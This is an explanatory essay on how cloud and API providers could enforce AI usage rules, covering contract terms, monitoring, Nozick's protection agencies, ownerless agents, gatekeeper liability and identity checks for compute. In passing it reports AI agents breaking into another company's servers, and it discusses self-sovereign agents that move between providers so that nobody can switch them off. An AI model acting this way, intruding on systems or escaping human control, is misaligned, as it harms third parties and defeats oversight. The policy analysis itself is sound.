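# Cloud and API providers as enforcers of AI usage rules

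## What cloud and API providers can refuse, and to whom

Most people and firms use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through cloud providers and application programming interface (API) providers. A cloud provider rents out the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. An API provider hosts a model and answers requests sent by clients' programs; the client receives the answers but never holds the model. Both kinds of provider publish a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what a client may not do with the service, and can withdraw the service from a client who breaks it. They could therefore enforce rules on AI even if no law required them to.

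Standard contracts already give providers much of this power. Suppose a firm of ten people sells hotels a program that drafts replies to guests' complaints. The program uses Claude, a model made by Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from many makers. AWS's standard Customer Agreement, last revised in June (AWS, 2026), requires a valid email address and form of payment to open an account, and the firm accepts it with a click. Because Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, the firm also accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* and incorporate Anthropic's usage policy.

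The firm now has to enforce AWS's terms on its own customers. If it learns that a hotel clerk's use of the program breaks those terms, it must immediately suspend the clerk's access, even though the clerk has never dealt with AWS and has probably never heard of Bedrock.

### The layers of supply

Five layers lie between the chip factory and the hotel's front desk, and each has its own way of refusing to serve the next.

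| Layer | Examples | What it can do to those it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Decline or limit a sale |
| Compute provider | AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Check account details, cap usage, suspend or close the account |
| API provider | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock | Verify identity and purpose, slow or cap use, block single requests, suspend, terminate, report to the authorities |
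| Application | The hotel-software firm | Cut off an end user |
| End user | The hotel clerk | Nothing further down; can report misuse |

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, counts seven stages because it adds the suppliers of training data and the platforms that support applications. It also treats model developers and cloud companies as separate actors. This distinction matters on a service like Bedrock, where the host often did not make the model. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock in its own name, while AWS itself sells the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, under the licences Alibaba published with them.

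Many companies operate at several layers at once. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power, makes the Gemini models and sells applications built on them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observed that the most advanced AI research was taking place at, or in partnership with, hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, citing OpenAI's collaboration with Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to AWS and Google Cloud. Some hyperscalers, such as Meta, mainly supply themselves. This limits how well providers can act as a check, because a company that trains models in its own data centres has no outside supplier to refuse it. Heim and colleagues wanted any rules for compute providers to cover this internal supply, so that an AI company could not avoid them by saying it was not a customer.

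Chip makers, cloud companies and API providers differ in how selectively they can refuse service. A chip maker can withhold a shipment but cannot block the answer to a single question. According to Heim and colleagues, a compute provider has billing records and basic technical data on how a client uses the hardware, which are probably enough to estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was training a model or running one. The provider cannot learn more detailed facts, such as what data went into the training, without direct access to the client's code and data. AWS promises its clients that it will not look at their content except to provide the service or to comply with the law. An API provider must receive the text of each request to answer it, so it can refuse one request and serve the next. A cloud company that objects to something inside a rented machine will usually have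 to shut off the whole machine.

### What providers can do to a client

The mildest step a provider can take is to ask clients who they are. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock require business clients to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. The company began asking some users of its consumer chatbot for identification later, in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that a revised privacy policy, effective on 8 July, allowed for checks of age or identity "in certain circumstances", which the company did not specify.

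A provider can also require approval before a client starts. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company stopped making developers wait for a review of their applications in October 2022. The following month it stopped requiring them to register those applications, and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. The version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 requires approval for clients with national-security, law-enforcement or intelligence purposes and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A firm that only builds a feature on a model, like the hotel-software firm, does not need this approval. OpenAI thus requires approval where the use is especially serious or where it could not otherwise tell who the final user is, and monitors other clients after they start.

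Providers monitor usage largely with automated tools. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Human reviewers and user reports supplement these tools. Filters can stop a request before the client gets an answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes such real-time safeguards and adds that a block does not necessarily mean the user broke a rule. Security researchers and life scientists can apply to verification programmes for adjusted safeguards, so an identity check can widen a client's access as well as end it.

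For suspected violations, Anthropic reserves the right to "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". Throttling means slowing the service down. Under the equivalent clause in the AWS Customer Agreement, AWS may suspend a client immediately upon notice if the client's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party", could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend a client for material breach, unpaid bills or bankruptcy. A suspended client still owes any fees AWS bills for the period. The AWS service terms set a gentler procedure for prohibited content stored on its machines. AWS notifies the client and may remove the material or suspend the service if the client has not acted within two business days.

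AWS may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, even if the customer has done nothing wrong, and so may Anthropic under its Bedrock terms. AWS may also terminate immediately if the problem that justifies a suspension cannot be fixed.

Reporting to the authorities goes beyond enforcing the contract, and the published policies mainly provide for it in cases of child sexual abuse material. Between April 2024 and March 2025, Anthropic reported 859 images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. All came from services Anthropic runs directly, as its cloud partners do their own screening.

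Almost all of these clauses use the word "may", so the provider can act against a client but doesn't have to. Someone who has no contract with the provider but could be harmed by a client's use of AI has no right under such a clause to insist that the provider act. The contracts also limit the provider's liability for its mistakes. Anthropic disclaims liability for any loss a client suffers from a suspension. AWS caps most liability to a client at what the client paid for the service over the previous 12 months. The client must also cover AWS's losses if a third party sues over the client's use. A wrongly refused client can appeal to OpenAI, which promises to "work to make things right". Clients who dispute a decision under Anthropic's Bedrock terms must go to arbitration if informal talks fail.

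### Where the rules come from

A provider's grounds for refusal come first from its own policy, and these policies vary in detail. The Acceptable Use Policy of AWS (2021) fits on a page. It forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, violating the rights of others, promoting violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, breaking into computer systems, and spam. A supplement from AWS (2025) adds prohibitions for AI services, including intentional disinformation and the use of a person's voice or likeness without consent. Anthropic's policy is many pages long and also regulates the client's own procedures. For instance, a firm that uses Claude to screen job applicants must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Providers can change these policies without first getting the client's agreement. A change to AWS's terms takes effect when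 AWS posts it, and a client who keeps using the service counts as having accepted it.

The second source is a supplier's policy, passed down the chain by contract. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company and to the end users of products built on it, so it covers our hotel clerk. On Bedrock, however, AWS does much of the enforcement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for violations of AWS's own terms and the model makers' terms. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days for this purpose, and its staff may review what a classifier flags; certain large clients are exempt until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's models, except those whose parameters anyone can download, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS does not share the retained material with the model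 makers, so they do not see this evidence of possible violations of their own terms.

A provider may also cut off a client because the provider has lost its own supplier. AWS may terminate a client's service immediately if its relationship with a partner that supplies the underlying technology ends. Anthropic may suspend a client if one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts Anthropic off. A firm that builds its product on these services could therefore lose it overnight because of a dispute between two larger companies, even if the firm did nothing wrong and had no say in the dispute.

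Law is the third source. Heim and colleagues note that compute providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material, to protect personal data and, in some places, to restrict terrorist content. Governments can intervene much more abruptly. Techzine reported that in mid-2026 the United States blocked foreign users from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shortly after their release. The AWS agreement permits immediate termination to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities", which can include requests that are not legally binding.

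Governments are also customers, and they have unusual bargaining power. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case. The same government can therefore write the rules for providers, informally ask them to drop a customer, and negotiate looser terms for itself. When a provider refuses someone, it can be hard to tell whose rule it was applying.

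### Public goods, external harms and free-riding

Whether providers have good reason to use these powers is partly a question of economics, and three ideas help to answer it: external harm, free-riding and public goods. Suppose a building has ten flats and a street door that does not lock. A tenant who props the door open to save a walk downstairs exposes the nine other households to burglars. This is an external harm, because it falls on people other than the one who chose the action. A new lock would cost £200 and would be worth £50 to each household, or £500 in all, so the building ought to have one. But no household buys it alone, because it is worth only £50 to each. Each household also has a reason to wait for the others to pay, since the lock would protect everyone regardless of who contributed. Enjoying a benefit that others pay for is called free-riding, and it leads people to supply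 too little of that benefit. The lock is a public good for the building, because one household's safety takes nothing from another's and those who pay for the lock cannot keep its benefit from those who don't.

Suppose a criminal gets into the hotel-software firm's account and uses the model to write fraudulent emails to pensioners. The pensioners are not the provider's clients, so their losses are an external harm. To catch the fraud, the provider has to pay for monitoring and staff, give up the revenue from the account, and annoy some honest clients with questions. Much of the benefit goes to the pensioners, who pay the provider nothing, and some goes to rival providers, who share in the industry's better reputation without spending anything. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, stress that computing power is excludable, meaning a supplier can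 give it to one person and withhold it from another. This makes refusal possible, but the safety it produces is mostly not excludable, so a company cannot easily charge for it.

Providers still have some reason to act. Several of the grounds for suspension in the AWS agreement concern AWS's own systems, customers and legal exposure, which the company would protect out of self-interest. That motive is missing when misuse would harm only outsiders.

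Providers may also refuse clients who pose no safety risk, out of self-interest. Anthropic's Bedrock terms forbid clients from using the service to build a competing product. OpenAI forbids clients from using its models' outputs to train substitutes for those models, on the grounds that a copy may acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. This safety concern may well be valid, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and its wording alone doesn't show which purpose will guide how OpenAI applies it.

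Cloud and API providers have the power to refuse service, and they have mixed reasons for using it. It is unclear whether a few of these companies could end up enforcing safety rules on nearly everyone who uses advanced AI, and whether they would do so for the benefit of themselves, their clients, a government, or people outside the contract.

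## The view that a few providers will come to police AI clients on their own

One view is that enforcement will develop from ordinary business. Each provider would look after its own clients and limit its legal exposure, a few providers would end up serving almost everybody, and their separate rules would become common rules for AI without anyone planning it. The case for this view draws on a fifty-year-old argument about private police forces, recent proposals for dealing with AI agents that have no owner, and the history of email spam. The argument about private police explains how order could arise without a plan, but it relies on a feature of policing that cloud companies lack.

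### How protection ends up with one agency

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick set out to answer anarchists who held that any state must violate people's rights. He asked what would happen if people lived without a government, in what philosophers call the state of nature, and mostly behaved as they ought to. Following the 17th-century philosopher John Locke, he assumed that each person has rights to life, liberty and possessions and may personally punish anyone who violates those rights.

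People who judge their own cases overestimate the harm they have suffered and punish too harshly. The other side retaliates, and neither can end the feud in a way the other trusts. The weak cannot punish the strong. So neighbours form mutual-protection associations, in which everyone answers any member's call for help. Everyone is then permanently on call, and the most paranoid member can summon all the others by claiming a grievance. If the association stayed out of quarrels between its own members, it would probably break up, and aggressors would join it for the immunity. It therefore needs a procedure for finding out who is right when members quarrel.

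The next step is division of labour. Some people take up protection as a job, and firms called protection agencies sell protection policies at different prices. An agency doesn't want a client's private revenge to draw it into a fight, so it refuses to defend him against reprisals unless it approved the revenge beforehand. Nozick thought an agency that applied this rule among its own clients would reduce private enforcement between them to almost nothing. Murray Rothbard, the anarchist economist whose objections had prompted Nozick to take up the subject, wrote in a reply carried by Mises Daily that agencies might or might not adopt such a rule, since each would decide for itself what to sell.

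Sooner or later two agencies disagree about a case, as when one believes its client was robbed and the other believes its client is innocent. Nozick considered three outcomes. The agencies may fight, and if the same one keeps winning, the loser's clients move to the winner. Each may instead win the fights near its own headquarters, so that people move house or switch agency until each agency has its own territory. Or the two may be evenly matched and agree to send their disagreements to a third judge to avoid endless, wasteful battles. In every case nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes. Nozick calls the agency or federation of agencies that runs this system the dominant protection agency.

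Most markets don't end up dominated by a few providers. A loaf from a small bakery is as filling as a loaf from a large one. Nozick argues that protection is different because its worth depends on how strong everyone else's protection is. A policy from the second-strongest agency loses value each time somebody buys from the strongest, so the weaker agencies go into a spiral of decline.

In an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the philosopher Eric Mack describes a more peaceful route to the same result. People want their disputes settled cheaply under familiar rules, which is easier if the other party belongs to the same agency or network. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has two agencies, one with 600 clients and the other with 400, and disputes arise at random. A client of the larger agency has about a 60% chance of facing someone under the same rules, compared with about 40% for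 a client of the smaller one. If 100 people switch to the larger agency for that reason, the chances become 70% and 30%, and the next 100 have a stronger reason to follow.

In Nozick's account, a state emerges without anyone intending to create one. He called this an invisible-hand explanation, which attributes a pattern that looks designed to the actions of people who weren't trying to produce it. He compared it to the way money could emerge from barter, as traders came to accept whatever goods other traders would accept.

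### What the dominant agency owes to outsiders

Some people, whom Nozick called independents, will still refuse to join and insist on judging and punishing wrongs themselves. The dominant agency will stop an independent from punishing one of its clients by a method it considers unreliable. Anyone may resist unreliable punishment, so the agency claims no special right to do this, but only it is strong enough to act on its own judgement against everybody else. It publishes a list of acceptable procedures, and it will tend to find its own sound and other people's doubtful. Nozick called this a de facto monopoly, meaning one that rests on strength rather than a legal grant.

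The independents can now complain that they have lost the ability to credibly threaten a client who wrongs them, even though their own methods might never have hurt an innocent person. Nozick answered with a principle of compensation, under which people who make themselves safer by forbidding someone an activity that only might cause harm must make up for the disadvantage they impose. His example was a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. Almost everyone drives, and being unable to is a serious handicap, so those who gain from the ban should help pay for taxis. The principle does not require people to compensate someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

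The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them against the agency's own clients. Suppose the most basic policy costs £100 a year and an independent used to spend £30 a year defending himself. If he can't spare more, the agency must contribute £70 and may charge him the other £30. An independent who can comfortably afford the full £100 gets no contribution.

Nozick expected almost everyone to end up paying, even though clients could seemingly free-ride by leaving and waiting for the subsidy. The subsidised policy is basic, it goes only to people who would struggle to pay, and it covers them only against the agency's paying clients. Free riders remain exposed to each other, so the more of them there are, the more a full policy is worth.

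Mack is sympathetic to Nozick's derivation of the minimal state but worries about the result. A company that is allowed to decide whether a competitor's service is reliable enough to be on the market holds political power, and he thinks it will probably use that power to its commercial advantage. Nozick's minimal state has customers and shareholders but no constitution or voters to restrain it.

### Where the likeness to AI providers fails

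Each of Nozick's steps has a rough counterpart among compute and API providers.

| Nozick's step | Counterpart in AI | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours answer each other's calls | Firms warn each other about abusive accounts | A warning obliges nobody to act |
| People hire an agency | Clients use a provider that screens for misuse | Clients pay for the model, and the screening mostly restricts them |
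| Agencies clash over a verdict | One provider bans a client and another accepts him | Both decisions can stand indefinitely |
| One agency becomes dominant | A few providers serve nearly everyone | They can still keep different rules |
| The agency forbids self-help | Providers refuse a client | The client can run a downloaded model on his own hardware |
| The agency compensates independents | Verified researchers get looser safeguards | A provider owes a refused client nothing |

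The comparison matters most where agencies clash, because Nozick's whole argument depends on those clashes. Agencies use force, and two of them cannot both carry out opposite verdicts on the same man. Providers only withhold a service. If one provider bans a gang for writing fraudulent emails and a second accepts the gang the next day, neither has defeated the other. The first provider's honest clients are no worse off for having chosen it, and the second provider has gained some revenue, so the two have no reason here to move towards a shared judge.

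The spiral of decline is also missing. A small provider's model doesn't give a hotel worse answers when a larger provider signs up the hotel across the road. The cloud market may still concentrate because chips and data centres are expensive, but that would be a different process, and a few large providers could dominate the market without agreeing on which clients to ban for misuse.

Providers could supply some of the missing pressure through a boycott, refusing to deal with anyone who uses a lax competitor. This would make the lax provider less attractive to honest clients. Nozick considered a similar boycott of "outlaw" agencies that attack people, but doubted it would work. It works only if the outlaw's clients cannot keep their membership secret and lose more from being shunned than they gain from the outlaw's extra coverage. Both conditions look hard to meet for cloud computing. Companies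 rarely know which provider another company rents from, and a client that the lax provider serves well loses little when other providers shun it.

Nozick's agencies also protect the people who pay them, and those people buy protection because they fear being robbed. An AI provider that stops a client from defrauding pensioners restrains a paying client to protect strangers, so the demand that made Nozick's agencies grow is largely absent.

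Nozick's treatment of independents carries over better, at least as a moral standard. A security researcher's questions about software flaws may look just like an attacker's. If one provider turns her away, she can try another, and it would be odd to say that anyone has forbidden her work. But if every major provider turns her away, the effect is close to a prohibition. She is then like the epileptic driver, barred because she belongs to a risky group although she might never have hurt anyone. By Nozick's principle, the people who are safer as a result would owe her compensation. Anthropic's verification programme for such researchers resembles the compensation in kind that he had in mind, but it is a favour that the company could withdraw.

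Nozick's dominant agency also differs from AWS and OpenAI in having no government above it. Courts and legislatures can order these companies to serve a client or to drop one, which limits how far any provider could go.

### Agents with nobody behind them

These gaps matter less if the client is software that no person answers for. The economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard discuss this case in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay published on 18 August 2026. They call an agent untethered when nobody can meaningfully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution.

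They begin with a case in which the agents had a known owner. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face knew whom it could sue. But there are many ways an agent could end up without an owner who can be held responsible. Its owner might release it on purpose, or die. It might belong to a shell company with no money, or to somebody in North Korea. It might come from a long chain of agents that created other agents, or run on a model that several people had altered in turn.

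The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Cowen and Pearson explore one reply, which is to make sure it has money to lose. Regulators require banks to hold capital so that the owners take the first losses, which makes banks more careful. Requiring AI agents to hold assets might make them more careful too. Cowen and Pearson explicitly describe the essay as exploratory and do not recommend the idea.

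Three things would have to be true for it to work. First, the agent must persist long enough to suffer the penalty. This is hard to ensure because an agent is basically a short program that calls a model again and again, and its owner (or the agent itself) can swap the model, the program or the memory. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed to get around this with a registered "Algorithmic Corporation". The agent acts for the corporation by signing with a secret cryptographic key, and the law treats whoever holds the key as the corporation. Cowen and Pearson still see an "incidence problem", because the corporation pays the fine but the thing that made the decision may start using a different key.

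Second, the agent must care about money. Cowen and Pearson think most would, because running takes computing power and somebody has to pay for it. Even an agent that wanted only to read Proust could afford less computing power for reading after a fine.

Third, a legal system must be able to find the agent and take its assets, and those assets must be large enough to cover the damage it might cause. The economist Steven Shavell called a shortage of assets the judgment-proof problem. An agent with $10,000 can lose at most $10,000, whether it might cause $10,000 of damage or $10 million, so the threat of a penalty does no more to discourage the larger harm. Insurance might fill this gap if agents had to buy it before buying computing power, as drivers must before driving. The insurer would then have to assess how dangerous each agent was.

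Nozick raised the same question about people when he asked whether a society may forbid risky acts to someone who has neither the money nor the insurance to pay for an accident. He concluded that if it may, it must compensate anyone the ban seriously disadvantages, and they could spend the compensation on insurance. Whether anyone would owe software such compensation depends on whether software can have rights, a question Cowen and Pearson leave aside.

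### Enforcement through the firms an agent needs

An agent with no owner will not register or post capital just because a statute requires it. Cowen and Pearson would therefore put pressure on everyone the agent has to deal with. They would start with compute, since no agent can run without it, and make a registered identity a condition of renting it. People and companies that did business with an unregistered agent could become liable for the harm it caused.

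Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University takes the model for this from the law of the sea. A ship that flies no country's flag is stateless, which is itself a reason for the authorities to act. Under Rajagopalan's proposal, an unregistered agent would likewise be "presumptively unlawful, and every compliant provider may refuse it". A court can also arrest a ship and sell it to pay the people it injured, even if nobody can find the owner, and an agent's capital could be used in the same way. This compensation is the proposal's main benefit for non-clients, the people an agent can harm who have no contract with anyone who serves it.

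James Broughel, who writes on regulation, describes capital under this scheme as an admission fee to the legitimate economy. He defends using intermediaries because they may be the only party the law can reach, but only if the rule is public, enacted by law, and directed at conduct that nobody defends.

Providers already have the permission implied by "may" in Rajagopalan's formula, since their contracts let them refuse almost anyone. The threat of liability would make them refuse an agent that pays its bills, but Cowen and Pearson say this would require new liability law and large changes in how compute providers grant access. Their essay doesn't discuss protection agencies, dominant or otherwise, or the temptation for a provider to free-ride by leaving the checks to its competitors. They come closest in a footnote, where they observe that checks at the point of renting compute may work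 as long as a small number of firms own most of it. The essay therefore supports the claim that a few providers could police agents, but gives little reason to think they would start on their own.

Cowen and Pearson also admit that determined agents will find ways around the scheme, and that it mostly catches agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Broughel replies that this is true of nearly all regulation. The know-your-customer checks that banks use to verify who holds an account miss many false identities, but people don't generally conclude that banks should stop checking. He would judge the scheme by whether it improves behaviour at the margin.

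That seems right for ordinary fraud, where stopping half of it helps a lot. It's less reassuring for rare disasters, where the few agents that get through may cause most of the harm. Cowen and Pearson similarly worry that a right to hold money would favour the agents that want it most and have the fewest scruples about getting it.

### A shared list of bad agents

Dean Ball's *On the Loose*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, offers something closer to Nozick's shared judge. Ball writes about "self-sovereign" agents, a term he takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. These agents earn their own money, pay for their own computing power and can move between providers, so no single person can switch them off. He thinks their arrival is inevitable, and he opposes a complete ban because it would shut the harmless ones out of lawful work and push them towards crime.

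Ball's alternative is to give each agent a permanent identifier, like a US Social Security number. An agent that works for someone would have to show who that is when it visits a website or places an order. An agent with no human behind it would have its own identifier. If it committed crimes, it would be blacklisted, lose access to the legitimate economy and have its assets frozen, while law-abiding agents could keep trading. Ball would still let people post anonymously on social media, but would let no one open an anonymous AWS account with access to large-scale computing.

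The blacklist could apply to the individual agent or to its whole model family. If it covered the family, serious crimes by some copies of a model would get every self-sovereign copy blacklisted. Ball likes the incentive this creates. He expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and a family-wide blacklist would give them a reason to make their successors behave. But it would also punish copies that did nothing wrong. By Nozick's standard, those copies would be strong candidates for compensation, if software can be owed any.

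The comparison with protection agencies is weakest because a client refused by one provider can try the next. A shared list would fix this. A single finding of misconduct would count against an agent with every provider, and the providers would start to look like Nozick's federation with its common court. The list would also make it easier for providers to act together against clients they merely disliked. Ball says nobody is close to building such a system. He thinks a start-up or a non-profit might be best placed to do it, with government as a partner, since he expects an effort led by the US government to fail.

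### How mailbox companies came to police spam

Email shows that private companies can impose rules on strangers across a whole network. Spam exists because sending a message costs almost nothing. Broughel points out that a charge of a penny per message would have ended it, but no one could collect the charge, because email runs on an open protocol and much spam comes from hijacked computers whose innocent owners would have received the bill. Control came from the receiving end, where a handful of companies now run most inboxes and filter or block what they don't trust.

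Large email providers now set specific requirements for bulk senders. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced rules that would take effect in February 2024. Google applied its rules to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must publish a list of the servers allowed to send their mail, sign each message cryptographically, and publish instructions for handling messages that fail these checks. They must also offer one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much spam arrives, because spammers can authenticate their messages too.

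This is impressive private rule-making, because a shop in Lisbon that has no contract with Google must still meet Google's technical standards to send bulk email to customers who use Gmail. But email was easier to police than AI for two reasons. A mailbox company that blocks spam is protecting its own users, who would complain or leave if it didn't. And a spammer can reach a Gmail user's inbox only through Gmail.

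The precedent of mailbox companies, which demanded identification from senders, fits poorly when a provider cuts off a client for defrauding outsiders, because the victims are not the provider's users and the fraudster can look for another provider. It fits much better when an AI agent visits a site that the provider hosts. Suppose an agent tries thousands of stolen card numbers on a hotel's booking site. The cloud company that hosts the site has a paying client who wants the agent kept out, and the agent cannot book that hotel through anybody else's server. Here a few large hosts could plausibly demand identification from every visiting agent, even if no law required them to. This would protect hotels that pay for hosting, but it would do much less for a pensioner who receives a fraudulent phone call.

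### A prediction that could fail

In its strongest form, the view is that providers will go well beyond guarding clients' websites and converge on refusing dangerous clients, even without a legal duty and even when the victims would all be outsiders. The way to test this is to measure diversion, the probability that a client refused by one provider gets equivalent service elsewhere.

Researchers could test this view by taking every client that the five largest providers cut off for misuse in a given year, excluding cases where the law required it, and measuring what share had equivalent service from another provider 90 days later. If the view is right, that share should fall from year to year in countries that have passed no new liability law, both for clients who defrauded outsiders and for those who attacked the provider's own systems. By the end of 2029, an agent that can show neither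 who is responsible for it nor a registered identity of its own should also be unable to rent large-scale computing power from any of the five. If the share stays level, or falls only after a legislature makes providers liable, private incentives were not enough.

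## The view that governments should require providers to enforce the rules

If providers have commercial reasons not to turn away dangerous clients, a legislature can require them to do it. Governments already require airlines to check passengers' identities and keep some people off planes, and banks to report suspicious customers. Researchers have worked out in some detail how cloud companies could do similar work, mainly with clients who train very large models, but very little of this is law.

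### When to make a bystander responsible

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who neither committed a wrong nor benefited most from it, but might have prevented it. He had in mind people like accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He defined a gatekeeper as a private party who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation. For example, an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts may stop a company from using them to sell shares. Gatekeeper liability gives her a reason to refuse by penalising her if she signs.

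Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied this theory to internet companies and quoted Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers him.
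- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who face more questions or lose a service they need.

The condition about deterrence holds for some AI clients and not others. If a hotel chain uses a chatbot to deceive its guests, a court can fine the chain, and there is little need to involve its cloud company. Direct penalties do much less to deter a gang in another country, an agent with no owner, or a small firm that could cause damage worth hundreds of times its assets. The condition is harder to apply to developers of the largest models, because they are easy to find and governments could regulate them directly. Heim and colleagues want governments to do that as well. They worry that regulators rely on developers' own reports, which may be unreliable, and a developer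 who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to fear even a large fine.

Providers' own incentives are inadequate mainly when the victims are third parties. Requiring AWS to protect its own network would add more paperwork than safety, because AWS already has an incentive to protect it.

The condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet. A law helps because it binds competing providers at the same time, which no provider's own policy can do. It should work best for large training jobs, since few companies own enough chips to run them, and worst for small requests, since a refused client may be able to download a model and run it at home. A provider may also be unwilling to enforce the rules if it owns part of the client it is supposed to police, or is itself the client.

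The cost of enforcement depends on what the law requires a provider to detect. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who refuse people on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence them. A provider acts as a bouncer when it refuses an account to a company on a sanctions list, which is fairly cheap. To decide whether a biologist's questions are innocent, it would have to act as a chaperone. An accountant can do that for a few dozen clients she has known for years, but a provider with a million clients knows hardly any of them. In Kraakman's third role, the whistleblower, a provider alerts the authorities and leaves the decision to them.

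Very large training jobs that a developer might want to hide therefore come closest to meeting all four conditions. The case for a duty is weaker for everyday misuse through an API, even though an API provider sees far more of what its clients do than a cloud provider does.

A badly designed duty can also discourage companies from monitoring their users. Zittrain describes two American cases from the 1990s about defamatory messages that users had posted on online services. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court believed it did not screen what users uploaded. Prodigy, which presented itself as a family service and removed objectionable posts, lost in 1995 because the court treated it as a publisher and held it to a higher standard. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the decision the following year. Laidlaw (2010) notes in *A framework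 for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that the new law shielded services both when they failed to act on unlawful content and when they restricted it. An AI law that punished providers only for misuse they knew about would again discourage monitoring, since a provider could protect itself by not checking for misuse.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues would give compute providers four roles.

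As a securer, a provider protects its clients' models and data from theft. This takes guards and locks, up-to-date software, and barriers between clients' work. Good security at one provider protects every AI company that rents from it. It also supports enforcement, because someone who steals a model's parameters can use the model without an API and ignore its usage policy. The authors think present defences are probably good enough against opportunists if clients do their part, but not against persistent, well-resourced experts.

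As a record keeper, the provider stores basic information about who used its machines and how much, most of which is already in its billing records. If an AI system later injured someone, investigators could use the records to identify who built it. Under the proposal, detailed records would stay confidential unless an investigation or court case required them.

As a verifier, the provider checks what clients claim. Suppose a developer must notify the government before it trains a model above a certain size, and it says it is training only several small ones. The provider compares that claim with the amount and pattern of computing it can see, and flags a mismatch. The provider can't see the finer details of a job, but some newer chips may eventually let a client prove one fact about it without revealing the rest.

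As an enforcer, the provider refuses, slows or stops a developer's work. It might withhold computing power from a developer that has no licence, or pause a job that exceeds its permit. Providers can easily cut off an account, but they would need rules about when they must do it, a formal way to communicate with the regulator, and a clear division of authority between the two. The authors also want developers who are refused to be able to appeal.

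The proposal applies only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and its definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. Its authors say the same roles could help if governments chose to regulate those services too. As written, though, the scheme would not require anyone to stop the criminal who writes to pensioners through a hotel-software firm's account.

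Heim and colleagues call their proposal a conceptual model, not a blueprint ready for use, and acknowledge its problems. The most serious is that a leading developer and its provider are often the same company or financial partners. Both profit from fast progress, which gives them unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections and a scheme for whistleblowers, and they would consider licensing providers and using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. With these measures, the government would be supervising providers fairly intensively and would lose much of the saving from using a private intermediary.

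Another problem is that if only one country imposes these duties, developers of risky projects can rent computing elsewhere. Some governments may compete for the business by staying lax, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate tax. One possible response is a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. This could persuade other countries to adopt such oversight while the United States and its allies control the making of those chips, but it would be less persuasive if they fell behind.

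### Identity checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. They preferred this to banning Chinese clients outright, because a ban would push clients towards foreign suppliers that the United States could not watch. Cloud companies can also cut off access to rented chips at any moment, which a country cannot do with chips it has exported.

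The threshold is a number of operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so only companies that could easily afford the paperwork would have to do it.

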